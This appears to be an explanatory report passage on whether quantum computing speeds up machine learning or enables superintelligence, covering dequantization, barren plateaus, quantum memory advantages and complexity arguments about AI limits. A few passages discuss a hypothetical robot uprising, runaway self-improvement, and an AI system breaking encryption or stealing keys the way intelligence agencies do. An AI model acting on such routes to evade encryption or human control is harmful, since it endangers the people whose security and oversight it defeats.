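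When a problem meets these conditions, the speedup is probably real. Harrow and colleagues showed how to rewrite any quantum computation as a system of linear equations, so an equally fast ordinary algorithm could simulate every quantum computer efficiently. They also showed that if the running time grew only as a power of log κ, where κ is the condition number, quantum computers could solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time, including all the NP-complete ones.

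A large language model doesn't fit these conditions well. Its weights are billions of stored numbers that no short formula generates. To produce each word or word fragment, an ordinary chip needs roughly two operations per weight used, so it would have finished by the time a quantum computer had loaded the weights one by one.

### The recommendation algorithm and what survived

A quantum computer could avoid reloading the data if it had **quantum random access memory** (QRAM), which would let it look up many stored numbers in superposition. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) recounts that in March 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that relies on QRAM. It takes a table of m users' opinions of n products and assumes that users fall into a small number k of taste groups. The algorithm was one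 of the most convincing exponential speedups in machine learning. Its running time grows as log(mn) times a power of k, whereas the best ordinary methods took time proportional to the size of the table or the length of its sides.

*A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) removed the exponential advantage. Tang, an 18-year-old student of Aaronson's, had set out to prove that no ordinary algorithm could match the quantum algorithm's speed, but noticed that the quantum algorithm's data structure also helps an ordinary computer. It stores each user's row as a tree of sums of squares. If a row contains 1, 2, 0 and 2, the squares are 1, 4, 0 and 4, so the top of the tree holds their total, 9, and the two branches below hold 5 and 4.

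A program can walk down the tree, choosing each branch with probability proportional to its sum, to pick a product with probability proportional to the square of its entry. Measuring a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries would give the same probabilities. Tang's algorithm uses such samples to find a small part of the table that captures the main taste groups, then samples a recommendation from it. Its recommendations are as good as the quantum algorithm's, up to constant factors.

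Tang's algorithm was impractical. Its running time grew as roughly the 12th power of k, which is a trillion for ten taste groups, and it assumed that the system knew a constant fraction of all possible opinions. But it showed that the quantum advantage was at most polynomial, and other researchers soon "dequantized" many more learning algorithms in the same way. Aaronson said in 2022 that the challenge was now to find useful exponential speedups that "resist Ewinization", after Tang's first name.

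In *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) established how large the remaining gap can be. They measure a matrix by a number ρ, whose square is roughly the number of strong patterns it contains. For a fixed condition number and accuracy, quantum algorithms need about ρ lookups and the best ordinary ones about ρ⁴. For ρ = 100, ignoring smaller factors, that is 100 lookups compared with 100 million. They proved that in the worst case no ordinary algorithm can reduce the ρ⁴ lookups by more than a factor of order log ρ, a result that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol discovered. The matrices used in the proof have about ρ² rows and columns, so an ordinary program can solve the problem by reading all of the roughly ρ⁴ entries.

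A fourth-power speedup could be useful even on slow quantum hardware, but the theorem covers only the number of lookups, not the resources needed to run the memory. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, note that running a quantum random access memory (QRAM) takes so much ordinary computing that the same processors could often solve the task on their own.

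Tang's method doesn't remove the exponential speedup for sparse systems of N equations with a small condition number κ. In those systems ρ is at least √N/κ, so an ordinary algorithm that takes ρ⁴ steps would need at least N²/κ⁴, too many to match the quantum algorithm. Such systems can encode any quantum computation, but they are not typical of machine learning.

### Trainable quantum circuits

Another idea is to replace the neural network with a quantum circuit whose gates have adjustable angles. As in QAOA, an ordinary computer tunes the angles, here to reduce the circuit's error on the examples. *Quantum computing models for artificial neural networks* (2021) cites an argument that training these circuits is NP-hard too. As with neural networks, that alone needn't matter in practice. A more serious problem is the **barren plateau**, where the error is almost the same for nearly every choice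 of angles.

Suppose a circuit rotates each of 50 qubits by its own angle, and the goal is for all of them to read 0. At random angles, the chance of that averages 2⁻⁵⁰. Adjusting one angle usually changes the chance by even less, so the user would need more than a quadrillion runs to find out which direction is better. Gradients in ordinary neural networks can also be tiny, but a computer calculates them directly instead of estimating them from random measurements.

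The plateau disappears if the user scores each qubit separately and averages the scores, because changing one angle then has a noticeable effect. But an ordinary computer can easily calculate that average, one qubit at a time. In this example it could calculate the original score too, because the qubits never interact. Ordinary computers can often calculate the scores of circuits with interacting qubits as well, once those circuits are made trainable.

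*Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2023) explains why avoiding barren plateaus can make a quantum circuit possible to simulate on an ordinary computer. The measured quantity lives in a space with 4ⁿ dimensions for n qubits. If the circuit can spread it across the whole space, its overlap with the starting state is usually tiny, which creates a plateau. Designers avoid this by confining the quantity to a much smaller space, but an ordinary computer can then keep track of it. Cerezo and colleagues found that this was possible for every standard method they examined, although some simulations first need a batch of measurements from a quantum computer.

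They don't claim that it is always possible, and they constructed an artificial exception. A good choice of starting angles might also avoid the flat regions. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) agrees that a circuit without a plateau isn't necessarily easy to simulate, but all of its examples are.

*Stacking the Deck* (Khatri, Zohren and Matos, 2026) describes a family of circuits in which adding layers makes classical simulation harder but also makes the circuits harder to train. With 50 qubits and three layers of ten simple circuits each, the paper's formulas give about 10¹¹ steps for the best known classical simulation and 75,000 gates for one quantum run, ignoring constants. But the guaranteed variation in the error is so small that detecting it could take around 50 billion runs, which would require more operations in total than the classical simulation.

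Experiments on ordinary data have not been encouraging either. *Quantum Encoding Agents* (2026) cites a study by Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld that compared 12 quantum models with classical ones on 160 datasets and found that the classical models often matched or beat the quantum ones. The quantum models were small, so this is weak evidence about future machines, but the results show no sign of an advantage that would grow with size.

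### A proved saving in memory

Researchers can construct data that only a quantum computer can learn from efficiently. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) describes a classification task whose labels depend on discrete logarithms. A quantum program can calculate these with Shor's algorithm and learn to classify new examples accurately. If discrete logarithms are hard for ordinary computers, no ordinary polynomial-time program does much better than guessing. Researchers don't yet know whether any natural dataset contains a pattern like this.

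Zhao and colleagues have a stronger case, because their result covers standard learning tasks and doesn't assume that any problem is hard. The computer processes random samples of data one at a time, as they arrive. The tasks are to estimate a property of the solution to a large system of equations, to classify items by drawing a flat boundary between two groups, and to find the main direction in which the data vary (principal component analysis).

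For a problem of size N, a quantum computer needs roughly N samples and a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log N. An ordinary computer with memory of order N⁰·⁹⁹ can't solve the same problem with that many samples. If the data keep changing while the underlying pattern stays the same, that ordinary computer needs a number of samples that grows faster than any power of N.

The method, **quantum oracle sketching**, builds each query out of samples without storing them. Suppose a query should flip the sign of some of 1,000 amplitudes, and the computer receives 100,000 random samples, each showing whether one amplitude should flip. If it should, the computer turns that amplitude by 1.8 degrees, then discards the sample. Each amplitude comes up about 100 times, so for those that should flip, the turns add up in the quantum state to about 180 degrees, which reverses their sign.

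A program that makes Q queries needs about NQ² samples, and Zhao and colleagues proved that this can't be improved. The memory advantage therefore requires a problem with a more than quadratic gap between the number of quantum queries and the number of ordinary ones. They use Forrelation, which takes a fixed number of quantum queries but nearly N ordinary ones. Grover's search has only a quadratic gap, so their theorem gives it no memory advantage.

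The quantum computer needs exponentially less memory, but both kinds of computer need about N steps to go through the data, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary one with enough memory may be faster in practice. None of their tasks is NP-hard, since an ordinary computer that can store the data solves them all in polynomial time. The result is unusually secure in that it would hold even if ordinary computers could match quantum ones in polynomial time, as the December 2026 rumour about P = BQP suggested.

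Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in single cells. They estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could match ordinary streaming programs that used about 10,000 times as much memory, and other methods that used a million times as much. These figures come from numerical simulations that predicted the algorithm's performance from its guarantees, without running the full quantum circuits. The competing programs were general-purpose, and software tuned for a particular dataset might need less memory. A million times 60 is only 60 million numbers, which fit easily on a phone, so the saving would matter only for much larger datasets.

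One of the researchers wrote in the Quantum Frontiers post *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* that 300 logical qubits could outperform an ordinary computer built from every atom in the observable universe. The post adds that observing this advantage would take "universe-scale datasets and processing time", and that the results don't yet imply an immediate use for large language models.

IBM's July experiment had 70 logical qubits, which is more than sixty, but it completed only thousands of logical operations, according to The Quantum Insider's *IBM and University of Chicago Demonstrate Verified Logical Quantum Computation* (2026). In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, Markidis (2026) compiled circuits for comparing just eight short DNA sequences. The circuits used nine qubits and 1,024 samples, and were still about 420,000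 to 960,000 layers deep after optimisation.

The memory advantage also requires samples to reach the quantum computer while it is running, but most current systems accept only complete programs prepared in advance. Markidis avoided this problem by building the circuits on an ordinary computer beforehand, but the proved memory advantage no longer applies to that version. In a larger simulated test with 32 sequences, the method found related sequences 99% of the time, using about half as many samples as there were short fragments in the data. Useful answers may therefore need fewer samples than the theory suggests, although the circuits are still far too deep.

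### Learning from quantum experiments

Quantum computers have a clearer advantage when the data are quantum states. *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of studying an unknown n-qubit state that an experiment can produce repeatedly. A conventional laboratory measures each copy separately and analyses the results on an ordinary computer, while a quantum-enhanced one stores copies in a quantum memory and can measure several together.

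Joint measurements help because some properties of a quantum system can't be measured together on a single copy. For example, measuring a qubit's spin along the vertical axis destroys the information about its horizontal spin. But one joint measurement on two copies can reveal both whether their vertical spins agree and whether their horizontal spins agree. This gives information about the size of each property, though not its sign.

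Huang and colleagues proved that for one task of this kind, a conventional laboratory needs on the order of 2ⁿ experiments, while one with quantum memory needs only a fixed number. More computing power can't close the gap, because the conventional laboratory's separate measurements don't contain enough information. This difficulty differs from that of an NP-hard problem, where the computer has all the information from the start.

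They tested the idea on Google's Sycamore chip, using up to 40 qubits to hold two copies of a 20-qubit state. Even with noisy hardware, they needed far fewer experiments than the theoretical minimum for any conventional method. But *Random unitaries in extremely low depth* (2024) notes that noise reduces some of the exponential advantages in this field to large polynomial ones.

In that demonstration, the chip itself prepared the states to be studied. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that moving a quantum state from a separate material or sensor into a quantum computer is still difficult. If engineers manage it, the AI system that analyses the results needn't be quantum. Huang and colleagues used an ordinary neural network, trained on simulations of fewer than eight qubits, to interpret measurements from the larger systems.

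## Would quantum hardware unlock superintelligence?

In May 2020 Peter Chapman, then chief executive of the quantum computing company IonQ, predicted that a machine able to learn any intellectual task would need quantum hardware. "It's likely Strong AI isn't classical," he said in VentureBeat's *IonQ CEO Peter Chapman on how quantum computing will change the future*, using an older name for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Quantum Insider's *IonQ CEO* (2020) reported this under the headline "Strong AI Will Likely Be Quantum AI, Dammit". People who link quantum computing to AGI or superintelligence may be claiming that quantum hardware is necessary, that it is sufficient, or that it speeds things up.

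Chapman claims that quantum hardware is necessary. *AI and Quantum Computing*, a blog post from the networking company Extreme Networks, hints at this too by asking whether AGI will require us to "rethink the very nature of computing itself".

Claims that quantum hardware would be enough to produce superintelligence appear mostly in headlines. OODA Loop's *Quantum Computing Could Achieve Singularity In 2025* (2025) is an example. The singularity is the point at which machines improve themselves too fast for people to follow, and it did not happen in 2025. Quantum Zeitgeist's *The Compute Singularity and Quantum Computing’s Inevitable Role* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that "the takeoff has started", but Altman was writing about AI systems that run on ordinary chips.

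The most modest claim is that quantum computing would speed up AI. Slashdot quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that "quantum computing can accelerate AI". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in 2013 that quantum computing would be one of several technologies behind the singularity. Chapman also expected faster training, because a quantum computer "can work on the problem in parallel". This is the familiar mistake of thinking that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. He admitted to VentureBeat that he hadn't spent enough time on machine learning to really understand it.

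John Koetsier's article *A Quantum Physicist Told His Team ‘I Think AGI Is Here.’* gives little support to any of these claims. In it, he interviewed Mykola Maksymenko of the quantum software company Haiqu and asked whether quantum computing, AI and agents might add up to AGI. According to Koetsier, an AI agent had convinced Maksymenko that AGI was here by redoing half a year of his PhD work in a weekend and finding a bug he had missed. Maksymenko called this "weak AGI". Nothing in the story suggests that a quantum computer made the agent more intelligent. The agent was speeding up a physicist's quantum research.

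### Thinking without qubits

In 2026, AI systems running on ordinary chips proved the Riemann hypothesis, the Unique Games Conjecture and the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These results are counterexamples to the claim that such difficult intellectual work requires quantum hardware. They don't prove that ordinary hardware can reach superintelligence, because mathematics is only one kind of intellectual work. But anyone who still thinks quantum hardware is necessary would need to name a kind of thinking that requires it and explain why proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't.

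Chapman's reason was that the brain is an electrochemical computer. He argued that ordinary machines couldn't simulate the chemistry inside a neuron "even after a million years" of progress in chips. He may be right about exact simulation, since chemistry is quantum mechanical, but that matters for AGI only if an intelligent machine has to copy the brain in that much detail. Chapman noted that early artificial neural networks had "very limited success". About two weeks after his interview appeared, OpenAI published GPT-3, a forerunner of today's language models, which don't simulate brain chemistry.

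Others believe the brain relies on quantum effects. The physicist Roger Penrose began with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the result that any consistent set of rules for proving facts about arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so they must be doing more than following such rules. *Paradigms for computation* quotes his conclusion that they are "not using a knowably sound calculation procedure". He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the extra ingredient is a quantum process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons.

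The main physical objection to quantum computation in the brain is **decoherence**, the loss of interference when a quantum system interacts with its surroundings. The brain is warm and wet, while many quantum computers work only near absolute zero. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas a neuron takes at least a millisecond to act. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated 10 to 100 microseconds, which is still less than a millisecond.

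Even if Penrose were right, Chapman's company could not build the machine he describes. Penrose thinks the brain does something that no computation can reproduce, and that explaining it requires new physics. An ordinary computer can reproduce any quantum computation given enough time, so a quantum computer can't do anything uncomputable either. The argument from Gödel's theorem is also weak, because a mathematician can be sure that the unproved statement is true only by being sure that the rules are consistent, and people can be wrong about that.

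### An argument that learning is intractable

The popular argument also assumes that hard search problems hold AI back. The most serious academic case for a similar view is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), which claims to prove that nobody can feasibly build human-like or human-level AI by learning from data.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has a perfect supply of examples, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. A string of n bits describes each situation. Ingenia must find a program, no longer than some limit K, that chooses human-like behaviour more often than chance. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

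The standard for success is very low. If people might do either of two things in a situation where ten are possible, a random guess would be right 20% of the time. The program only has to beat that by a margin such as 1/n², where n is the number of bits describing the situation. With 100 bits, being right 20.01% of the time would be enough. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to succeed reliably, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

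Van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance to show that this task is still intractable. The input is a source of random strings, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than flipping a coin. The problem is to tell which, and Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard.

A fast learning method for Ingenia's task would give a fast method for an NP-hard problem. One could run the learning method on the labelled strings several times, test the resulting programs on fresh strings, and see whether the best one beats coin flipping. If it does, a perfect program must exist, because in the other case, no short program does that well.

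Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may look human in casual tests but will fail rigorous ones. They extend this conclusion to particular abilities such as language and reasoning. They argue that building a mind out of separately learned parts wouldn't help, because if the parts could be combined efficiently, the whole task would be tractable after all.

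Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in this proof. The proof requires a learning method that works for any source of examples that a computer can sample efficiently, but Ingenia only needs one that works for human behaviour, which is a single, highly structured source. The labels in Perfect-vs-Chance might come from a cipher with a hidden key, and a method could fail on those but still learn well from people.

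Guerzhoy checked this by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. Every step still works, so the proof would also show that computers can't learn to classify those photographs, which a neural network did in 2012. It would equally show that they can't learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. The mistake is like calling a particular formula hard because 3-SAT is NP-complete, when many formulas are easy.

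A defender could try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes some very hard computations. Guerzhoy replies that people write down intermediate steps, which would make their behaviour easier to learn, and that they mostly follow known procedures. An AI system that couldn't predict messages someone encrypts with a secret random key would hardly be less human-like, since nobody could predict them.

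Any repaired proof would also have to account for **inductive bias**, the built-in assumptions that make a learning method better at finding some patterns than others. For example, one type of neural network learns well from photographs because its design suits the structure of natural images. Other designs may suit human behaviour in the same way. Guerzhoy claims that the theorem doesn't rule out such learning, but doesn't claim to have proved it feasible. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) presents the case as an example of how stating a sceptical argument precisely can expose its flaws.

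Even if the theorem were sound, it would be a poor reason to want a quantum computer. If a quantum machine could do Ingenia's task in polynomial time, the same reasoning would give a fast quantum method for NP-complete problems. NP would then lie inside BQP, which most experts doubt. Anyone who thinks this kind of intractability holds AI back has the same reason to expect it to hold back quantum AI.

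### What hard problems do to capable agents

Other writers have argued that complexity limits what an AI system could achieve once it existed. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern rebuts several versions of this argument, including one by the technology writer Ramez Naam. Naam supposed that designing an intelligence of level N takes effort proportional to N². An AI system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, so there would be no runaway improvement.

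The 70% is the square root of 2, about 1.41, divided by 2. But by the same rule, a team of level 1 could have built only a system of level 1, and Naam assumed that it built one of level 2. If the team's effort was enough for level 2, an AI system of level 2 that worked equally long would build one of about 2.8. The next would reach 3.4, and later generations would approach 4 without passing it. Returns diminish in this model, but the process still leads to a system about four times as intelligent as its original designers. With ten times as much hardware, the ceiling would be 40. Gwern's objection to the 70% figure is simpler: a system can always match its own intelligence by copying itself.

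Nobody knows how to measure intelligence on such a scale, so these numbers are not predictions, but they illustrate Gwern's main point that the consequences can be very large even if difficulty rises steeply. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and that difference was enough for people to take over most of the planet, whatever the return on each added neuron.

Gwern also disputes the assumption that intelligent agents have to solve the hardest cases exactly. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, yet programs have found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1.9 million cities around the world that is within 0.05% of the shortest. One planner that translates its problems into satisfiability solved an example with almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. Such performance isn't guaranteed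 in general, but a delivery company or an AI system can still use the results.

Naam had mentioned protein folding as a problem that can become exponentially hard. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from known structures to predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them, without solving the general problem. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold had predicted that some mathematical problems would always be hard enough to keep people in work. Gwern noted that computers had already surpassed people at chess and Go, which are also computationally hard, and developments in mathematics in 2026 have made Myhrvold's prediction look even less plausible.

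Small advantages can also add up. By their ratings, a leading chess program of 2016 would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his best. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. Neither player can calculate perfect chess, but the program only has to make fewer mistakes than its opponent. Gwern quotes Aaronson making the same point about a hypothetical robot uprising, in which the robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" of humans.

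Sometimes an approximate answer is useless. Changing one bit of a 128-bit encryption key usually turns the decrypted message into nonsense, so an AI system can't work towards the key by finding keys that are nearly right. But an intelligent agent has other options. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described how the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post, tapped cables between data centres and stole keys. The agency read much encrypted traffic without a fast method for solving the underlying mathematical problem.

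People have general intelligence without needing to solve NP-hard problems efficiently. A commenter on the LessWrong page for Gwern's *Complexity no bar to AI* wrote that if complexity forbade general intelligence, "then we wouldn't have it". The same commenter still considered complexity a decent heuristic, especially for approximate solutions to typical cases, and that seems right. Adams (2026) goes further in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, preferring computational hardness to vague notions of intelligence as a basis for judging what AI can do. Hardness is better defined, but we can infer very little from a worst-case theorem about how well an agent will do at its actual work. Gwern also concedes that the argument in *Complexity no bar to AI* doesn't predict how powerful AI systems will become.

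The popular argument that quantum hardware would unlock superintelligence requires NP-hardness to limit intelligence, since otherwise there is no barrier for the hardware to remove. Even if NP-hardness does limit intelligence, Grover's speedup only moves the barrier to problems about twice as large.

### A machine that solves satisfiability

The claim that quantum hardware would be sufficient for superintelligence would be much more plausible if a quantum computer could solve any satisfiability problem in practical time, because such a machine could do far more than improve scheduling.

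A computer that could solve NP-hard problems efficiently could find mathematical proofs. Suppose a proof of some conjecture may be at most a million symbols long and must be written so that a program like Lean can check it. At eight bits per symbol, eight million true/false variables can encode any text of that length. More variables and clauses encode the program's steps in checking the text, and the clauses can all be satisfied only if the program accepts it. The resulting formula has a solution exactly when the conjecture has such a proof.

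The machine could produce the proof even if it answered only "yes" or "no". For the seven-clause formula at the start of the report, the user first asks whether a solution exists, and the machine answers "yes". The user then sets x to true and asks again. The answer is "yes", so x can stay true. With x still true, setting y to true gives "no", so y must be false. Setting z to true then gives "yes", which completes the solution, 101. A formula with n variables takes at most n + 1 questions.

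In 1956, before anyone had defined P or NP, Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann asking how quickly the work of finding a proof of length n must grow as n increases. If it grew only as n or n², he said, a machine could replace the mathematician's thinking on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

The machine could also learn. Fortnow argued in a 2009 survey that if P equals NP, learning becomes easy, because a computer can find the smallest program that fits the data. The search can be written as a satisfiability problem in which the program's bits are the variables and the clauses require it to give the right output for each example within a set number of steps. The user then lowers the permitted length until no program fits.

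A short calculation shows why the smallest program would be useful on new data. Suppose a program is wrong on more than 1% of all cases. The chance that it fits m random examples is less than 0.99ᵐ. There are about 2 to the power of a million programs of up to a million bits (125 kilobytes). With 70 million examples, 0.99ᵐ is so small that it is very unlikely that any of the bad programs fits them all. So if the machine finds a program within that length that fits, the program will almost certainly be right on at least 99% of new cases from the same source.

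The same machine could handle Dr. Ingenia's task if a short, efficient program for human-like behaviour exists. People don't always act the same way in the same situation, so the machine would look for the program that matches the most examples. Unlike any known learning method, it would succeed even if the examples looked like the output of a cipher.

A machine that solved NP-complete problems quickly would transform science and AI, but it might not be enough for superintelligence. It could search only for things that a program can check quickly, and no program can reliably check whether a novel is good or an economic policy wise. The machine could learn to predict people's ratings of novels and then search for the text with the highest predicted rating, but it would tend to find texts that the predictor overrates. The machine would also still need data, and often experiments to produce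 them. Aaronson, in the passage that Gwern quotes, says a proof of P = NP "might hasten a robot uprising" but wouldn't guarantee one. The proof might not even provide a usable algorithm, since one that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is useless in practice.

No known quantum algorithm comes close to providing it either. Finding a million-bit program with Grover's search would take about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ checks. Even a search over 80 variables, enough to encode ten characters of text, would take thousands of years by the earlier estimate.

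### What an AI system could do with a quantum computer

The speedup claim is easier to defend if AI systems use quantum computers as tools for particular jobs, the most promising of which is simulating molecules and materials. Chapman quoted Richard Feynman's remark that anyone who wants to simulate nature had "better make it quantum mechanical". This is a sound argument about chemistry, though it fails as an argument about AGI. The running times estimated earlier were also far shorter for simulating a molecule than for solving an optimisation problem.

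Carmakers are interested in quantum computing because better battery materials could double or quadruple the range of an electric car. Slashdot lists partnerships between Daimler and IBM, Volkswagen and D-Wave, and Hyundai and IonQ. For an AI system designing such materials, a quantum computer would be most useful where ordinary approximations are unreliable and there are few laboratory measurements to learn from. Its results could also train an ordinary neural network to make quick predictions about similar materials. Better materials might eventually lead to better chips, and so to faster AI, but the AI system itself would not be running on qubits.

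A second use is codebreaking. An AI system with a large enough quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm to read messages protected by today's most common public-key encryption. This would be a serious danger, but it would not make the system more intelligent. Organisations are already moving to encryption designed to resist quantum attacks. In December 2026, AI models found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography, which suggests that an AI system might not always need a quantum computer to break it.

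The gains in search would be smaller. An AI system could send a difficult optimisation problem to a quantum computer, as it might to any other solver, and might sometimes get a better answer because the machine is faster. On present estimates, though, a quadratic speedup would save time only in very long runs, and an AI system could easily gain more by finding a better classical algorithm.

AI agents may at least make quantum computers easier to use. Maksymenko told Koetsier that he had seen an announcement that an Oxford team had loaded a genome onto a quantum computer. Genomics isn't his field, but Haiqu's agent worked out which algorithms the team had probably used, and he was soon loading a genome himself and tracing small mutations in it. Koetsier put the original project at three years and the agent's version at a couple of days, although copying a result is much easier than getting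 it the first time. Maksymenko believes current quantum machines can already do interesting work in physics and chemistry, though he says they are level with the biggest classical computers or slightly behind them.
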